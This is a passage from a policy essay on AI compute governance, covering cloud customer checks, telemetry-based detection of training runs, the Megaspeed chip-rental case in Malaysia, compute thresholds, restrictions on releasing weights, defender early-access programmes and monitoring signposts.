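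Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that customers' accounts of what they are doing can be hard to verify. Providers generally don't look at customers' code or data without permission unless maintenance or the law requires it. Some also sell "confidential computing", which uses chip features to make it technically impossible for the provider to look. Heim and colleagues think the same features might one day let a customer prove one fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

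A provider's records also cover only its own machines. Ansari notes that nobody combines these records across providers, and that they leave out computers a company owns and runs itself. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could share information about large customers, but warn that US competition law may restrict this.

### Telling training from inference

Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as inference. Both run the network forwards, but training also works backwards through it to find out how to change the weights, and this backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. The machines in a training run also tend to reach their peak power together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which operators had only about 3 per cent spare power for extra servers during training,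 compared with 21 per cent during inference.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected providers to be able to recognise large training runs from patterns like these. They knew of classifiers that were 95 per cent accurate, but thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since improved on that figure in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier used nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, without access to any code or data. It was 98.2 per cent accurate at telling training from everything else, though accuracy fell when the researchers disguised the training.

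Even that error rate could be a problem for a busy cloud provider. The classifier missed about 1 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work. If a provider had 10,000 jobs and only 100 were training, the classifier would flag 99 of them, along with about 300 that weren't training, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The provider could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers with very large clusters, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

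Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe to measure the power going into a single H200 GPU, so their method doesn't rely on readings from the chip itself. It separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it hadn't seen before. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies similar measurements, again on one GPU, to the narrower question of whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared.

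These experiments used at most eight chips, while Stargate Abilene has about 400,000. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole site, where smaller jobs run alongside the main one, but it tests its method on simulated power data. The evidence is therefore good for individual machines but weak for entire campuses. Ansari also warns that a site's power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Correctly detecting training also doesn't tell a provider what the model is for.

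### Four ways of holding the chips

How much a government learns from customer checks or cluster reporting depends on who owns the chips and who uses them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders usually don't know | New information from customer checks | New information from cluster reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer owns its site, such as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | What the developer runs | None, because there is no customer | Exact capacity |
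| A campus serves one tenant, such as OpenAI at Stargate Abilene | What the tenant runs | Little, because the tenant is publicly known | Exact capacity |
| A public cloud serves many customers | Who uses how much, and for what | Verified identities of large customers | Total capacity, but not how customers divide it |
| An intermediary rents out capacity abroad | Who the final user is, and sometimes who owns the chips | A great deal, if the checks reach the final user | Number and location of chips, but perhaps only the intermediary's name |

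Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape oversight by calling its computing "internal". Egan and Heim suggest that large companies could keep the same records on their own computing clusters that a cloud provider would keep on a customer's use. But the government would then rely on records kept by the company it wanted to check.

A campus with one tenant avoids some of this difficulty. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them, so a regulator could compare Oracle's billing records with what OpenAI reported about its training runs. This check would be useful even though OpenAI is already known to be the tenant, but it would be weaker than an outside audit because the two companies are business partners.

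A public cloud provider may know its customers well while the government knows almost nothing about them. The US proposed a rule requiring providers to identify foreign customers but never put it into force, and it wouldn't have covered American customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the variety of customers also makes it harder to work out what the machines are doing.

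When an intermediary is involved, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may use the chips from a different country. The building is the easiest part to find, but its owner may know the least about who uses the chips.

### Chinese companies' rentals in South-East Asia

The best-documented case of this kind involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and the South-East Asian rental business that the November 2026 rule targets.

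In November 2026, the New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a Johor site owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips* summarises the arrangement as people familiar with it described it to the newspaper. Alibaba would first promise to become a customer. Megaspeed would use that promise to raise money for the chips, then pay a company such as YTL to house them. Alibaba and its customers could then use the chips remotely. Infrawatch, an intelligence firm, also found computer systems on YTL's network at the site that carried Alibaba's name.

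YTL denies that its data centres helped divert chips to Chinese customers. It says it provides colocation, renting out space, power, cooling and network connections to companies that bring their own computers. It also says the November 2026 US rule doesn't affect this business, because the rule is aimed at chip importers and companies that sell computing power. If YTL is right, the rule doesn't require the owner of the visible building to find out who is using the chips inside.

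Corporate records reveal part of the chain. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment as security to a Singapore company called Apex Enterprise Solutions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Apex describes its business as "providing procurement activities". Its immediate parent is a holding company with "Cayman" in its name, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba. Finding this connection required tracing Apex's ownership, because neither Speedmatrix's name nor Apex's mentions Alibaba. The pledge shows a financial link, but not that Alibaba used the equipment.

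Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that some of the largest involved Apex, including a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it does not measure chips in use. It also includes about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

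Even these internal records don't identify the final users or show whether Chinese companies had remote access. They also contain no evidence that the hardware reached China, which is a separate allegation. The US blacklisted Megaspeed, Apex and related companies on 23 November over the possible diversion of chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

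Remote access alone might not have been illegal. BIS now reads its October 2023 export control as covering a data centre's main remote user, but The National Law Review (2026) explains that the text didn't expressly say so. An exporter could have read it as a rule about who received the hardware. Before November 2026, many operators therefore had little legal reason to record who used the chips remotely.

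Nvidia required its cloud partners to provide some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That limit is just below the 50 per cent share at which BIS now says a rental always needed a licence. Nvidia may therefore have known more about these customers than the government of the country where the chips were.

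### What Malaysia asks data centres to disclose

Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of that capacity runs ordinary online services, so the figure doesn't measure Chinese AI computing. As of mid-November 2026, Malaysian rules still didn't require data centres to say who their end users were.

Malaysia's existing rules covered the movement of chips. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or ship them through the country. An investment bank quoted in The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* explained at the time that data centres keeping their chips in Malaysia had no new duties. A customer in China could use a chip in Johor without anyone needing a permit, because the chip stayed in Malaysia. When reporters asked about Speedmatrix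 on 12 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he couldn't see which law would apply if a company bought GPUs for its own use in local data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

Johari announced the same day that data centres would have to disclose more. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the planned law would cover electricity use and the number of GPUs imported, and that the government also wants to know who operates each site. This would amount to a form of cluster reporting. The article cites an argument that it is "virtually impossible" to tell how many AI chips a site has from its power use alone. That is true if the type of chip is unknown, but a government that knew the chip model could make a fair estimate and compare it with the import figures.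 The comparison would show whether many of the recorded chips were missing, but not whether an undisclosed customer was using the chips that were there.

Customer information is coming more slowly. In late November, Johari said his ministry didn't yet have details from operators about their customers in China, and would collect them "on an ongoing basis". The disclosure duty will apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The government expects to put a wider data-centre bill before parliament in 2027.

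Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the same article, found the lack of data understandable. Nobody had required operators to disclose their customers, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. Colocation companies might not know the final users at all. If only the building's operator has to disclose its customers, it could therefore answer honestly and still name only an intermediary.

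Malaysia is also telling operators not to host or serve the seven companies on the US blacklist. This instruction depends on the companies keeping the same names and corporate links. One of the seven, MSFusion, was a wholly owned Megaspeed subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 its only shareholder was a Cayman company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

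Governments may each have different information about who uses a data centre and not combine it. Singapore said that it "received limited information or assistance" from US authorities when it investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025.

### Where customer checks add most

This case broadly supports the argument that customer checks add least at the best-known sites and most among little-known, medium-sized customers. No identity check is needed to learn that SpaceXAI uses Colossus 2. Connecting Alibaba with Megaspeed's computers, however, took journalists, leaked records and company filings, and the connection is still incomplete.

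Megaspeed's order for 440 systems shows what "medium-sized" might mean. The systems were probably full racks, since they cost about $3.5 million each. If each held 72 B200 chips, the order came to about 31,700 chips, or 95 times the limit in the November rule. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, they would draw about 65 megawatts. That many chips is enough to train a very capable model, but even a single site holding all of them would be well below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI starts trying to track sites.

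Egan and Heim's original proposal focused on larger customers. They suggested a threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023, and saw the small number of customers affected as an advantage. Most of those customers would already have been famous, so the checks would have given officials few new names. The checks could still have been useful, for example if an unknown company suddenly asked for as much computing power as OpenAI, or if the government wanted proof of good security before a developer could rent a large cluster.

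The argument needs two corrections. First, a well-known site can have little-known users if it belongs to a public cloud, so the site's fame is a poor guide to what customer checks would add. Second, the hidden user may itself be well known. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and only its connection to the chips was obscure. Checks on such customers therefore need to trace ownership and payments, which takes more work than confirming that a company exists.

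The benefit also disappears among the smallest customers, because a single rented server rarely stands out even when the provider knows who rented it.

Identifying a medium-sized customer may not reveal what it is using the chips for, which is the most important question. Alibaba, for example, runs online shops and also develops AI models, so a provider that correctly traced a rental to it would still need to know whether the November rule's exemption for recommender systems applied. Detecting that the chips were training a model wouldn't answer that, because developers train recommender systems too.

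## How each view would change the rules, and the signs to watch

People who expect danger to appear first at a few huge sites want rules whose thresholds rise as the frontier advances. Those more worried about downloaded models and cheap training want rules that cover smaller users, or controls on the models themselves. Those who expect both frontier concentration and the spread of trailing capability to last usually favor overseeing the leading developers and helping people who could be harmed by the use of trailing models.

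### Raising and lowering a threshold

A government that raises its compute threshold along with the frontier has only a few companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that few officials understand AI well. If a threshold covers more models every year, those officials have less time for the newest risks, and smaller companies face more paperwork. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can roughly predict a model's abilities from the size of its pre-training run, though less accurately as developers rely more on other methods.

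The drawback of a threshold based on training compute is that it misses cheaper models with the same abilities. California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover.

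Lowering the threshold would keep such models within the rules, but the threshold would have to keep falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 758 H100s, like the one in the November 2026 rule, would have to fall to 84 in two years and to a single chip in about six. Long before then, it would cover university laboratories and small companies. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

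The policy of raising the threshold with the largest training runs suits what Toner calls frontier targets, such as early warning of new capabilities. Keeping a known capability away from criminals is a fixed-capability target, and it needs a threshold that falls as the compute needed for that capability falls. The table starts both thresholds at 10^26 operations. It assumes that each year frontier runs grow fourfold, as they did when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three.

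| Years from now | Threshold that covers only the leaders | Threshold that covers a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 x 10^26 | 3.3 x 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 x 10^27 | 1.1 x 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 x 10^27 | 3.7 x 10^24 |

After two years the thresholds are 144 times apart. A single threshold between them would cover many ordinary models but miss copies of the dangerous one trained with less computing power. Governments could instead set two thresholds with different duties, such as safety testing for the largest runs and registration for smaller ones. That would solve the problem for the largest runs, but the lower threshold would still fall towards the computing power of ordinary hardware.

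Regulators also have to decide which operations count toward any threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs or the compute another model used to generate training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher model in distillation and warns that leaving out discarded attempts would let developers hide much of their work.

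### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating companies instead of models. In their sample law, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A government could check this from a company's accounts without knowing where its chips are.

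They compare AI companies to banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank starts managing them badly. Similarly, a rule about individual large models could miss the danger if an AI company let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or combined many small models into a dangerous system.

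Regulating the company also makes it easier to decide when it must report. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so lawyers could dispute whether one is "new". Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and again before any decision likely to create serious risk.

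A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to disregard such divisions, as they already do in banking and labour law, especially because so few companies are plausibly at the frontier. Goemans and colleagues worry more that strict entry requirements would favour established companies and that compliance would become box-ticking.

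More seriously, the rule would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but they still think the leading companies would need special oversight because those companies' systems would present the newest risks. The problem is more pressing because the leading open models of 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies, and a US law would have little power over them however much they spend.

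Parts of this approach are already in use or under discussion. California's SB 53 starts from a compute threshold but puts heavier duties on the largest developers. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group, three US states have laws that require safety frameworks from frontier developers. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics fear that such a body would be captured by the industry or would regulate too heavily. To address these concerns, Lawfare proposes that a government agency supervise the body and that members be able to appeal to that agency and then to the courts.

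### Restricting the release of weights

If capability spreads quickly because a few companies publish their models' weights, a government could ask those companies to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models. This might gain more time than limiting compute. On the earlier estimates, a company with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be set back about one to three years if it lost access to open models, and one or two years if its compute were cut to a tenth.

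Such a rule should depend on tests of what a model can do, because some of the best open models need surprisingly little training compute. The tests would have to come before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The rule would cut off access to the best models for hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own machines, researchers who want to study a model's internals, and many defenders.

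The main difficulty is that every capable developer has to cooperate. If American companies withheld their weights but one Chinese company didn't, most of the delay would disappear. Governments could also forbid people to possess or use the most dangerous models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt it would work for long without close international cooperation.

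According to ARI, by August 2026 the US government was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, including closed ones, on "unspecified criteria". With a published test, developers would know what they had to avoid, and outsiders could judge whether a refusal was justified.

### What early access for defenders achieved in 2026

A developer can give a capability to defenders first instead of keeping it from attackers indefinitely. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. Anthropic expanded the programme in June, as Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*.

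In May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had used Claude Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

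Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and by late May had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to write fixes.

The gap between findings and fixes then widened. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. By 9 November, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes, bringing the totals to 37,966 and 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

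These totals make the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic had published only 7,349 of the findings, so maintainers may not have known about many of the others. Developers usually keep a new flaw private for up to 90 days, or until they have a fix. The count also seems to leave out fixes that partners made to their own software, since Mozilla's 271 alone would exceed the total. But some findings were less useful than they sounded. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

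Early access therefore seems to work for organisations that can pay staff to act on the results, but much less well for volunteers. Extra funding for repairs would probably help more than another model that finds flaws faster. Anthropic has partnered with an open-source security project to help maintainers sort through reports, and OpenAI's $1 billion for defenders includes training and support as well as access to its models.

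Biological defence needs different investments. Goemans and colleagues cite a US plan that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. This would make a pathogen's genetic material harder to obtain, whichever AI model an attacker used. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks will be too cheap and too hard to stop for any defence to keep up. If they are right about even one catastrophic attack, early access and resilience won't be enough.

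### Monitoring even small clusters

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want an international agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. They define this as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto important decisions. It would set these limits:

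| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Under 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Over 10^24 | Banned, with some exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model | Over 10^23 | Banned |
| Owning a cluster | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

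Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect few individuals. At 8-bit precision and half of full speed, the chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24. The limit would make it impractical to secretly break the training ban on a single unmonitored cluster. People could keep using existing models, including open ones, but couldn't retrain them heavily.

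The limit is about one forty-seventh of the one in the November 2026 rule, and it would apply to everyone instead of only to customers tied to certain countries. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Countries would therefore have to combine sales records, compulsory declarations, inspections and information from whistleblowers.

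Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, work that now takes sixteen chips would take one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. They dislike this but consider it necessary.

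Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would give up many benefits of better AI and could help authoritarian governments, but they argue that a private race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of concentrated power. Readers who accept their estimate of the danger may find this trade-off reasonable. However, the plan still depends on cooperation between two rivals, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

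Barnett, from the same institute, recommends cheaper first steps. Governments could require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. More renting would keep more chips in large data centres, but also make customer checks more important. Chips that count their own operations are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

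### Seven signposts

All but the last of the signposts below test the assumption that governments can find dangerous computing power and identify its users. The last tests whether defenders use a warning. The review levels are the author's own.

| Signpost | Latest value | Effect on the assumption | Review level (author's own) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of models that fit one gaming card | About 12 months (April 2026) | A longer lag strengthens it; a shorter one weakens it | Under 6 months for two leading small models in a row | Prepare defences before a capability's first public release |
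| Training compute of the best open-weight model | 5.8 x 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 (January 2026); later leaders may have used more | More compute strengthens it; less weakens it | Under 10^25 for a model within six months of the frontier | Add capability tests to compute thresholds |
| Developers that have trained above 10^26 operations | At least one, xAI, by a speculative estimate; probably several | A short, known list strengthens it; a long or incomplete one weakens it | More than 20, or one that governments discover only after release | Supervise the leaders as companies; require basic reports from the rest |
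| Open models' results on dangerous tasks | Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack; leading US models reached 28.5 (2026) | A wide gap strengthens it; a narrow one weakens it | Any complete run of AISI's 32-step attack, or a need for Anthropic's CB-1 protections | Warn defenders; seek limits on releasing stronger weights |
| Largest site as a multiple of the November 2026 limit | About 1,900 times, for Colossus 2 (November 2026) | Growth strengthens it; decline weakens it | Below 1,000 times, or no growth for 18 months while models keep improving | Rely less on lists of sites and more on developers' reports |
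| Largest known chip deal with an unconfirmed user | Megaspeed's order, about 95 times the limit | Fewer and smaller cases strengthen it; large new ones weaken it | A new case above 10 times the limit after 17 February 2027 | Extend customer checks to building owners and intermediaries |
| Published Glasswing findings that maintainers have fixed | 217 of 7,349, or 3 per cent (November 2026) | No direct effect; more repairs make a warning more useful | Still under 10 per cent in April 2027 | Pay for repairs before funding more searches |

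The best open model, Kimi K2.5, has already crossed its review level. It was less than six months behind the frontier when it came out, yet Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even if that estimate is somewhat low, the EU has good reason to ask whether its threshold still covers the models it should.

Some of these signs will appear too late to prevent the problems they reveal. Nobody can independently test an open model's weights until the developer shares them, which may not happen before release. Governments should therefore also watch closed models. After Mythos Preview's successful network attack in April 2026, for example, defenders had reason to think an open model might eventually do the same. The lag on gaming cards and the repair count also measure what has already happened, and a hidden chip deal may come to light years after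 the chips were installed.

Other signs depend on what companies disclose. Few developers publish their training compute, so the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is partly guesswork. Developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, so it could publish a better yearly count without naming anyone. The largest computing site is easier to check independently, with satellite images and permits. Epoch AI doesn't expect a site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so a pause of less than 18 months in the largest site's growth would mean little.

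A single figure crossing its threshold should prompt a review, not an automatic change in the law, because a small difference in a benchmark score can move some of these figures a lot.

The reviews should also start early, because rules take time to write. The US cloud rule took three years to get from an executive order to a proposal. If a rule takes two years and the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, the government has to start while the capability still needs nine times the level of compute that worries the government. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the government has to start at a hundred times that level.
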